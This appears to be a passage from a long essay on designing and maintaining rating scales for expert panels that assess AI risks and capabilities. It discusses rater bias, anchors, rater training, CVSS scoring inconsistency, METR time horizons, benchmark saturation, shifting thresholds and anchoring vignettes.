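Here *s*ᵢ is the severity of the item, *h*ⱼ the harshness of the rater and *t*ₖ the difficulty of reaching level *k*. If one rater is one unit harsher than another, the harsher rater's odds of picking the higher of two neighbouring levels are about 2.7 times the other's, whatever the item.

The correction matters most when different people rate different items. If harsh raters judge cyberattacks and lenient ones judge fraud, cyberattacks will look worse even if both are equally severe. The model can separate harshness from severity only if some people rate both. In the MIT study by Saeri and colleagues, the average expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, which is probably enough overlap to check whether some risks ranked highly because harsher experts rated them. The model would need adapting because those experts spread probability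 over the levels instead of choosing one.

A rater whom the model labels harsh may still be right, because the model only measures how far each rater is from the others. A panel that adjusts every pessimist's scores towards the average could remove its best information.

### Small gains from the scale itself

Early rating forms for employees often had only numbers or single adjectives along a line, and psychologists blamed their poor results partly on this lack of guidance. They hoped behavioural anchors would solve the problem, but the anchors disappointed them. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), several reviews agreed that a scale's type and format have very little effect on the quality of ratings, as long as the dimensions and anchors are clearly defined.

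Two of the best-known reviews are by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis (1975) and by Landy and Farr (1980). The second was a narrative review and did not calculate an average effect. Landy later recalled that it covered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* cites both reviews for its conclusion that changing the scale "has not been a particularly useful strategy". Schwab and colleagues suspected that the strength of behaviourally anchored scales comes mainly from the dimensions people define while building them, and less from the anchors.

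*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) tested the effect of anchors separately from the effect of carefully developed dimensions. Thirty students rated three professors on three kinds of scale. The first had dimensions developed by Smith and Kendall's method, with behavioural anchors. The second had the same dimensions without the anchors, and the third had dimensions that the researchers had chosen in advance. The experiment found some evidence that the carefully developed dimensions helped, but it could not establish much with only three professors.

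This research is weaker evidence against anchors than it first appears. The National Research Council warns that some studies used Smith and Kendall's method to develop the dimensions for every scale they compared. The scales without anchors therefore benefited from most of the same work, and these studies measured only the effect of adding printed anchors. An AI panel that replaces the word "severe" with "a loss of $100 million to $10 billion" makes a much bigger change. In the climate experiments, which are closer to this case, printing a numeric range beside each word clearly helped, though many readers still misunderstood the words.

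The raters were also unusual. Many of the comparisons used students rating their teachers, and *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* found only a handful of sound studies in which managers rated their own staff. Studies also measured success in different ways, a problem that Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) examined. For example, researchers often counted similar ratings across dimensions as a halo error, but an employee who gets high marks for both planning and leadership may be good at both.

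Anchored scales have performed well under favourable conditions. The National Research Council describes a 1978 experiment in which Borman showed people recordings of managers and recruiters at work. The viewers' ratings on carefully built anchored scales correlated with those of an expert panel at 0.69 for managers and 0.64 for recruiters. These correlations are higher than researchers usually find in real workplaces, where no two supervisors see exactly the same behaviour. Experts on an AI panel are more like those supervisors, because each has read different reports and tested different models.

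Landy and Farr's review found that having more than five levels did not make ratings more reliable, and that reliability fell with fewer than three levels or more than nine. This supports using five levels, as most of the AI scales do.

### Training the raters

Training has a better record than redesigning the form. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combines the results of earlier studies to compare four kinds of training. Raters can learn about common errors such as halo and leniency, the dimensions they will rate, methods of observing behaviour, or the standard that each level represents. In the last kind, called frame-of-reference training, raters study the standards, score practice cases and find out how their scores differ from the intended ones.

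Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. Both this training and anchors are meant to give everyone the same idea of what a level means. Raters can skip over an anchor, but training gives them a reason to reread it when they score a practice case two levels too high.

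*The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* reports that raters agreed more when their training matched the type of scale they would use. A panel rating AI should therefore practise on the final version of its own scale rather than rely on a general talk about bias.

This research is hard to apply to AI because training experiments usually measure accuracy by comparing trainees' ratings with those of experts who have studied the same recorded performance at length. No such reference ratings exist for the damage that AI will do by 2030. If the organisers write the answers to the practice cases themselves, they may teach the panel their own opinions, which would increase agreement whether or not those opinions are right. In one experiment with an unusually strict control group, practice and feedback made ratings more accurate. Teaching raters the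 standards increased their agreement but did not improve their accuracy further.

The safest practice cases for raters judging AI are past incidents with well-documented consequences. For future risks, a trainer can teach raters what "$100 million" covers but should let them judge how likely a loss of that size is.

### What happens with detailed criteria

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) shows how experienced people use a scale with extensive written guidance. Security teams around the world use it to rate software flaws. The user answers eight multiple-choice questions, such as whether an attacker needs physical access to the machine, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each score falls into one of five bands, from "none" to "critical". The official guidance consists of a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples.

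Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each score four common types of flaw. The users had an average of six and a half years' experience with CVSS. The researchers focused on three of the eight CVSS questions, which experienced users had told them caused arguments.

| Question | Flaw | How users answered |
|---|---|---|
| Does the attack need an action by a user? | Harmful code in a link that the victim must click | 76% yes |
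| Does the attack need an action by a user? | Harmful code stored on a web page | 58% yes |
| Does the attack come over the network or from the local machine? | A flaw in the Chrome browser | About 70% network, 30% local |
| Does the attack come over the network or from the local machine? | A flaw in Adobe Acrobat | About 40% network, 60% local |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Each of five flaws | About 60% no, 40% yes |

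When users split 60 to 40, two picked at random agree 52% of the time, barely more often than two coin tosses would. One participant said of the last question in the table, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

The guidance covers some of these questions directly. For harmful code stored on a web page, the victim's visit to the page counts as a user action in the worked examples, but 42% of participants chose the other answer. More than 30% had never read any of the official documents, and only about a quarter consulted them while scoring. Similarly, readers in the climate experiment gained little from a table of definitions that they could open with a button.

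Participants matched the official examples more often if they used the documents while scoring or did well on test questions about the documents. Neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge of the guidance made a measurable difference. All the personal factors together explained only about 12% of the variation, so Wunder and colleagues attribute the variation more to the questions than to the participants.

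The study also shows how much an agreement statistic depends on the distances assumed between answers. The researchers used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random answers would produce. For a flaw that lets an attacker intercept messages, about 60% of users chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", giving a coefficient of 0.75. For the Chrome flaw, 70% chose "network" and 30% chose "local", giving a coefficient of only 0.33. Users were no more divided over the Chrome flaw, but its coefficient was lower because "local" is two steps from "network" on the list of options, while "adjacent network" is one.

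Some participants worked backwards from the score they wanted. One thought that a minor weakness deserved a low score and admitted to choosing "physical" access arbitrarily to get it. Raters can do this with any scale that combines several answers using a known formula, including the composite scores for misuse. As a result, they can appear to agree on the individual answers when they only agree on the total.

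### Disagreeing with oneself

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of the 59, 68% put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band.

The share of individual ratings that changed was lower. The 59 people made 118 repeat ratings, and 51 (43%) moved to another band. If each rating has a 43% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two changes is 1 − 0.57², or about 68%, so the two figures are consistent. Of the changed ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like noise than a shift in what people believed about the flaws.

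These results probably overstate the inconsistency of CVSS as a whole. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions for the main study, and for the follow-up they picked two flaws that had divided people and two weaknesses that some participants did not consider flaws at all. No group scored without written criteria, so the study cannot show how much worse the ratings would have been without them. It does show that a long definition is not enough if raters don't read it or can't apply it to common cases.

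An AI panel could run the same check by repeating a few items in a later round. The MIT panel's rounds cannot be used for this because the survey filled in each expert's previous answers. How often members contradict themselves also gives a rough idea of how much agreement between members a panel can hope for.

### Agreement on the MIT panel

Saeri and colleagues give two versions of their consensus rule for vulnerability and responsibility. Both require 90% of ratings to be within one level of the median, but one also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, while the other requires more than 50%. Their chart descriptions mention only the 90% requirement.

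Each case in the study pairs one risk with one group, such as AI users. The study counted consensus among experts in 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable.

How far that is true depends on which version of the rule produced the figures. Suppose that, for some risk, half the experts choose the typical level, a quarter choose one level lower and a quarter want to go one level higher. If the typical level is 3, 50% of the ratings are on the median, too few under either version. If it is 5, those who want to go higher must also choose 5, so 75% are on the median and the case passes. The same end-of-scale effect lets top anchors pass retranslation too easily. A median of 5 normally means that at least half the experts chose 5,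 so the 50% requirement is almost always met there.

If the researchers used only the 90% requirement, the bias goes the other way, and the "moderately vulnerable" cases had the easier test. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 all count as close to a median of 3, while only 4 and 5 count as close to a median of 5. A consensus rate of 14% would then be strong evidence of real disagreement. The study's data are public, so another researcher could settle the question by applying each version of the test.

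We can't tell from either figure whether anchors work. The vulnerability scale had only verbal labels, from "not at all" to "extremely", although the survey did define vulnerability itself. The severity scale had detailed anchors, but the researchers set no consensus threshold for it because experts had spread their points over several levels.

Anchors would also have done little to reduce some of the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues think disputes about vulnerability are largely factual, while those about responsibility are largely about values. Two experts can agree on what "primarily responsible" means and on everything a data centre did, and still disagree about whether its owner should be held responsible for harm caused by a customer's AI agents.

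All the experts used the same severity scale, so the study cannot show what the anchors changed. The OECD's panels and the malware workshop had no comparison group without anchors either. Researchers could test the effect directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would randomly give half a panel the anchored scale and the other half the same five words without definitions, then ask everyone for a best estimate in dollars or deaths. If the group without definitions varied more in its ratings but not in its estimates, the anchors would have removed disagreement about what the words mean. Comparing the two groups' estimates would also show whether the anchors had shifted what people believed, as the vivid examples did in the lecture experiment.

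### Language models as raters

Language models are attractive for rating large databases because they can rate thousands of incidents without fatigue. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses one to rate every case in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm. Its developers say the model's ratings agree with a consensus of human experts about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. They give no figure, and in early December 2026 their website still described the supporting article as "forthcoming".

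A model can agree with an expert consensus as often as two experts agree with each other and still make more mistakes than either expert, because a consensus is less erratic than a single person. If experts classify incidents as low or high and are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, two of them agree on 68% of incidents. The majority view of three experts is right about 90% of the time, so a model that is right only 73% of the time also agrees with that majority on 68% of incidents. A fairer test is to compare both the model and a person outside the consensus group with the consensus.

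Percentage agreement would be especially misleading here because the tracker rates an incident as "negligible" for every kind of harm that nobody reported. A typical fraud causes no environmental damage and no injuries, so the model and the expert will agree on many easy ratings of 1, as the two raters at the start did on their 80 low incidents. A convincing article would report agreement separately for each kind of harm and for the higher levels.

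The evidence so far is modest. Mylius found that the tool's ratings differed from human ratings in about one incident in five. The developers have since used spot checks to improve the tool, so the present version may well be better. To confirm that, they would need to test it on incidents they didn't use to improve it.

Some disagreement comes from the incident reports, and neither people nor software can remove it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, consider uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm unavoidable in such reports. They discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the harm began or ended, and whether to count one incident or one per family. If 10,000 families had each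 lost $30,000, each loss would be "minor" on the severity scale and the total of $300 million would be "severe". A rater who counted each family separately would then differ by two levels from one who counted a single incident, however clear the anchors were.

If a model gives the same report the same rating twice, this shows only that its ratings are stable. Two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds.

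### Agreement without accuracy

The National Research Council points out that when several supervisors give an employee the same rating, they may share the same bias. In one study it cites, ratings by supervisors at the same level had a reliability of 0.73. But in a review of 23 studies with 3,178 workers, supervisors' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.27 with operational measures of performance. The two figures come from different workplaces, and the operational measures may have covered different parts of the job from the ratings. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that supervisors can agree fairly well when their ratings reflect something other than results.

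In an analysis by Hunter, employees' knowledge of their job had about twice as much influence on supervisors' ratings as their performance in a sample of the work. One explanation is that supervisors mostly talk to their staff, which tells them more about what people know than about what they do. AI experts could make the same mistake, because they see a model's answers and test scores far more often than they see anyone use it in an attack.

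The Council gives the example of a test that military psychologists developed during the Second World War to select bombardiers. People who scored well on it also did well in training. Several years into the war, concern about hit rates on bombing runs prompted a follow-up study, which found that the scores did not correlate with hitting the target.

AI panels can't yet check their forecasts for 2030, but they can test their judgement on past events. Organisers could collect 30 little-known cyberattacks from several years ago, show raters only the news reports from the first week, and ask them to choose a level for the final loss, which company accounts and court records have since established. If the raters agree closely but are usually two levels too low, rewriting the anchors will not help, because the raters understand the scale but underestimate the losses from cyberattacks.

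## Keeping ratings comparable while AI changes

A panel has to repeat its ratings of AI because new systems replace the ones it rated within months. If an item rises from level 2 to level 4 between rounds, AI may have improved, but the panel may also have seen better evidence, become more willing to use high levels, or read a reworded anchor. The fall in the OECD's numeracy ratings, for example, did not reflect a decline in AI.

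### Four reasons for a different rating

A panel can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose that in January 2026 it rates how well a model finds flaws in software, using a file of test results. A year later it rates the same model from the same file. It then introduces newer tests, a newer model and a revised scale, one after another, and rates again after each change. The figures are invented.

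| Date | Model | Test results | Anchors | Raters choosing level 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Old | Old | Old | 20% |
| January 2027 | Old | Old | Old | 30% |
| January 2027 | Old | New | Old | 45% |
| January 2027 | New | New | Old | 70% |
| January 2027 | New | New | New | 60% |

The old model with its old file is a reference item that has not changed, so the rise from 20% to 30% comes from drift in the raters' standards. Newer tests of the same model add 15 points, perhaps because testers have learned to get better performance from it. The new model adds 25 points, and the reworded anchors take away 10. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute the whole 40-point rise to AI progress.

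A panel needs several reference items spread across the levels, because standards can drift at one end of the scale and not at the other. It should also compare ratings only from people who took part in both rounds, and hide their earlier answers from them.

Drift differs from ordinary inconsistency because it moves ratings mostly in one direction. When CVSS users scored the same software flaws again, many ratings changed, but about as many went up as down. Suppose instead that 14 of 20 raters change their rating of a reference item, and 12 of the 14 raise it. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

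Dates in the question can also change the answer. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm up to September 2030, and they suggest tracking how experts' judgements change. If they repeated the survey in September 2027 with the same end date, only three of the five years would be left. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the panel's 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would fall to 1 − 0.785^(3/5), or about 13.5%. Readers might credit the fall to better safeguards. Moving the end date to 2032 would keep the period at five years, but AI would probably be more capable during those years.

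New evidence can look like a change in AI, as a recent dispute over the pace of AI development shows. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in an earlier document, and METR estimated 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A later panel would struggle to repeat the comparison using the same evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

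### How fast ratings age

The OECD's ratings from November 2024 and the MIT panel's from November 2025 were both seven months old when they were published, in June 2025 and June 2026 respectively.

METR's "time horizon" illustrates how much AI can change in seven months. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.8, in seven months. This growth does not convert into levels on the OECD's scales, because the tasks mostly involve software and nobody has established how many hours separate level 2 from level 3.

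The factor also depends on the period used to estimate the trend. In January, METR (2026) reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over seven months, these give factors of about 2.1, 3.1 and 5.3.

The models show a similar change. GPT-4o, which the OECD rated, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's newer tasks. OpenAI's o3, available when the ratings came out, had a time horizon of about two hours. GPT-4o was already six months old when the experts rated it, so this gap covers more than the publication delay. Claude Opus 4.5, released as the MIT panel was finishing, reached a little over five hours. By May 2026, a month before the panel's results appeared, the longest time horizon was about 16 hours.

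Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks, and AI does less well at it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time-horizon trend greatly overstates what AI can do on real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the first point. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's latest figure for the best public models is 50% success on tasks that would take a person 27 hours.

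But OpenAI's figures also show rapid change. In March its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, lasting four to eight hours. Whichever measure is closer to real work, a capability rating from seven months ago describes noticeably weaker systems.

Severity anchors go out of date more slowly, since "a million deaths" will mean the same in 2030, but the probabilities that experts assign to such outcomes can change as fast as AI does.

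### How anchors wear out

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it, and it then stops being useful as an anchor. In early 2026 METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 then completed so many of the tasks that its time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks could still show that the model was better than its predecessors, but hardly how much better. In April, Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

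When ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test by the ARC Prize Foundation, launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup. A panel that had used "solves ARC-AGI-3" as an anchor would now have to decide which result counted.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that METR's tasks were nearly exhausted only at a 50% success rate, and that plenty of room remained at 80% or 95%. This is a good reason to include a success rate in the anchor, and a panel can use a test for longer by raising that rate. However, METR explains that measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short. The result would also be sensitive to a few faulty tasks.

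Harder tasks solve saturation but make old and new results difficult to compare. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and seven weeks later thought this was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which looks close to the original prediction. But they used new, harder tasks, so the result doesn't show whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

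Anchors that compare a system with "current tools" change meaning as those tools improve, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose each new version of the chess-cheating app raises a beginner's chance of winning by 4 percentage points over the previous version. Every version is rated level 1 on the uplift scale, because level 1 covers increases below 5 points. After ten versions the chance has risen by 40 points, which would be level 3. A baseline with a fixed date, like the 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological threshold, prevents this.

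Money thresholds can also become easier to reach over time, including the $100 billion minimum for a financial catastrophe on the MIT panel's scale. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI played some part in a fifth of that, "AI-related" cybercrime would already cost $100 billion a year. This could happen without any increase in crime, because criminals will use AI for routine work just as they use email. The anchor should therefore count only the losses that AI adds. It should also state its price year, since 3% annual inflation cuts a fixed threshold's real value by about a quarter in ten years.

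### One company's thresholds since 2025

Anthropic has had most of these problems with its thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the protections tied to an earlier version of its lower weapons threshold. It had not concluded that the model had crossed that threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, which it had been able to do for earlier models. It called the decision precautionary and provisional.

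This was a sensible response to uncertain tests, but it added a third answer, "cannot rule it out", to a yes-or-no scale. A chart of Anthropic's protection levels would show a step up in May 2025, which a reader might mistake for a sudden gain in ability. The step marks the point at which the tests could no longer clearly rule out the higher level. Publishing both the level each model is known to have reached and the level whose protections apply to it would avoid the confusion.

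Anthropic never set an exact threshold for the cyber category in its policy. Anterola and colleagues quote version 2.2, which was in force when Opus 4 came out. It covered sophisticated attacks that a model might enhance or automate, but described the exact threshold as "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later, models completed a full attack on a simulated company network for the first time, but Anthropic had no cyber level that a historian of AI risk could use to trace the change.

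Anthropic set its threshold for AI research at the point where AI speeds up the company's work enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic did not believe its models had reached this threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) METR then estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

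AI may have crossed the line between August and October, METR may have had better evidence, or the wording could explain the difference. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. A reader who counts all progress would therefore place Anthropic practically at the line, while one who counts only AI's contribution would place it some way short. METR's index also covers only tasks that are easy to check, and "two years of progress" might mean something broader.

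Anthropic could make such revisions much easier to follow by re-rating a few old models whenever it changes a threshold. If Opus 4 fell below the old threshold but above the new one, readers would know that the threshold had moved.

### Fixed and moving comparisons

The OECD compares AI with human abilities because those abilities are "relatively fixed over time". For example, an ordinary person's eyesight will change much less by 2030 than the best vision software will.

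People tend to change which humans they compare AI with. Karnofsky (2025) observes in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that older tests compared specialised systems with the general population, while prominent newer ones compare general-purpose systems with experts. "Human level" may therefore refer to different people in 2025 than it did in 2015. The comparison group will also change if its members start using AI at work, so an anchor should specify people working without it.

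Even a fixed group can be hard to measure. METR times skilled contractors who are new to each task, and who probably take longer than someone who knows the project. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If the timed people were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An 8-hour horizon could then be anything from about 3.5 to 18 hours. The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out of the trend. (It would not cancel if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which the available data could not show.)

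Relative thresholds suit cases where the danger lies in speed. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring progress to establish a baseline trend, then checking whether a new model breaks it. They chose this approach because faster research could worsen many different risks rather than lead to one particular kind of harm.

Such a threshold needs a fixed baseline period. If auditors compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and stayed there would trigger the threshold once and then look normal. But the baseline period may itself be unusual. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster by comparison. Auditors could show the result for two or three baseline periods. For misuse, what an attacker can do matters more than the speed of progress, so a fixed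 comparison with unaided people or tools from a set date is safer.

### Beyond the top level

Once several systems reach level 5, a five-level scale can no longer rank them or show further progress. The OECD expects that future versions of its scales may need to cover abilities beyond the human range. It calls a system quantitatively superhuman if it does what people do, but faster or more accurately, which is already common at the bottom of the scales. A qualitatively superhuman system would do things that people cannot.

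Speed and accuracy have units, so a panel can extend those scales by adding larger numbers. Extending a scale to cover qualitative gains is harder because raters would be judging work they could not produce themselves, though they can often still check it. Mathematicians can verify a proof that none of them could find, and Rodriguez mentions that AI recently helped to settle a problem that had been open for 87 years. An anchor above human level could therefore be "solves problems that specialists have worked on for 50 years without success". Creativity and social skill have no equivalent of a proof, so a panel might only be able to record that a system has passed the top of the scale.

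Builders can reserve spare levels above today's best system when they first write the scale. How many they need depends on the width of the levels and the speed of progress. If each level covers a tenfold range of task length, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months rises by one level about every 12 months, so the scale needs at least three spare levels to last three years.

The anchors for empty levels describe systems that nobody has seen, and raters may treat the old top level as less extreme once there are others above it. If the builders add a level later, they should call it level 6 and leave level 5 unchanged. Redefining level 5 to make room would lower the ratings of old systems that had not changed. METR's time horizon avoids this problem because hours have no upper limit, although its tasks only go up to a certain length. Levels beyond human ability are still only a suggestion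 for the OECD's scales.

### Linking old ratings to new ones

Every published rating should include the version of the scale, the date of the rating, the systems raters considered and the date of the latest evidence they saw. METR comes closest to this practice. It keeps its old and new time horizons side by side and publishes a dated list of changes, including its March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake.

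METR has also tried rating old items again under the new version. When it replaced its tasks in January 2026, it remeasured 14 of its 33 earlier models.

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 16-fold | 59-fold | |

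Most of these changes were within the wide margins of error that METR had published, but the apparent progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 more than tripled. Someone who compared GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one would calculate a 25-fold improvement, which is wrong under both versions. No single factor would have corrected this, because the weaker model's figure fell and the stronger models' figures rose.

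METR had changed its testing software at the same time as its tasks. To separate the effects, it ran models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and concluded that the software explained only a small part of the differences. It could not repeat every measurement, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the old models. Expert panels can repeat their ratings more easily because they can store the evidence files they rated. When they revise an anchor, half the raters can judge about ten old files using the old wording, while the other half judge the same files using the new wording. The panel can then publish how the ratings at each level changed.

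Anchoring vignettes help correct for drift in the raters, which comparing versions of the text does not do. They are short descriptions of invented cases that everyone rates alongside the real question. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced them, using a survey that asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although only Mexico had competitive elections. They also gave higher ratings than the Mexican respondents to the same invented people, who had different amounts of political influence. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the order of the two countries reversed.

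For an AI panel, the vignettes could describe two invented hacking systems. System A writes convincing phishing emails but no working malware. System B breaks into a specified simulated company network in half its attempts. One rater judges both systems and the best real model available at the time on a five-level scale.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 | 1 |
| System B | 4 | 3 |
| Best real model | 3 | 3 |
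| Position of the real model | Between A and B | Level with B |

Over the two years, the rater has become stricter and now puts both invented systems one level lower. The real model's rating has not changed, so the raw figures hide the progress. To correct for this, the analyst replaces the rating with the model's position relative to the vignettes. Two vignettes give five possible positions: below A, level with A, between them, level with B, and above B. The best model has moved from the third position to the fourth. The analyst doesn't have to assume anything about the distances between levels, and can apply the method to each rater separately before combining the results.

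Comparing ratings through vignettes requires raters to apply the same standards to the invented systems as to the real one, and to understand the vignettes the same way each time. The second assumption could easily fail for AI. If companies improve their defences by 2028, "a company network" will suggest a harder target than it did in 2026, so the vignette should specify a particular simulated network. A rater who ranks the vignettes in the wrong order has probably misread something, and the analyst can ask about it. Real systems will also surpass the ones described, so the set should include a vignette well beyond the best current system.

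None of the AI panels discussed in earlier sections used vignettes. METR's repeated measurements of old models are the closest parallel, but they correct for changes in the tasks, not in people's standards. Vignettes would be easy to add, since rating two or three short descriptions per dimension takes only a few minutes.

The panel must also decide when to rate again. At METR's latest rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so an annual review can miss a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025, but Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues on the report, Clare and Prunkl, concluded that a yearly report was too slow and issued an extra update that October. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* cites their example of new reasoning models, which had raised the best score on one very hard exam from about 5% to 25% since the start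 of 2025. RAND plans to go further and have its Observatory assess biological tools as they emerge.

A panel could decide in advance which events would trigger new ratings. It might rate a dimension again when a model passes 90% of the test that an anchor is based on, when a developer releases a model that doubles the previous best result, or when an incident causes harm that the panel had rated at level 4 or above. Only the affected dimension would need new ratings, and a small group of trained raters could provide them, which would keep the cost down.

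Triggers of this kind prompt a review only after bad news or rapid progress, not when a feared attack fails to happen. Raters who meet just after a spectacular attack may also give higher ratings than they would a month later. A panel that relied on triggers alone would therefore tend to raise its ratings and seldom lower them. It should also hold a scheduled review, perhaps once a year, and use the same vignettes and reference items in both kinds of review.
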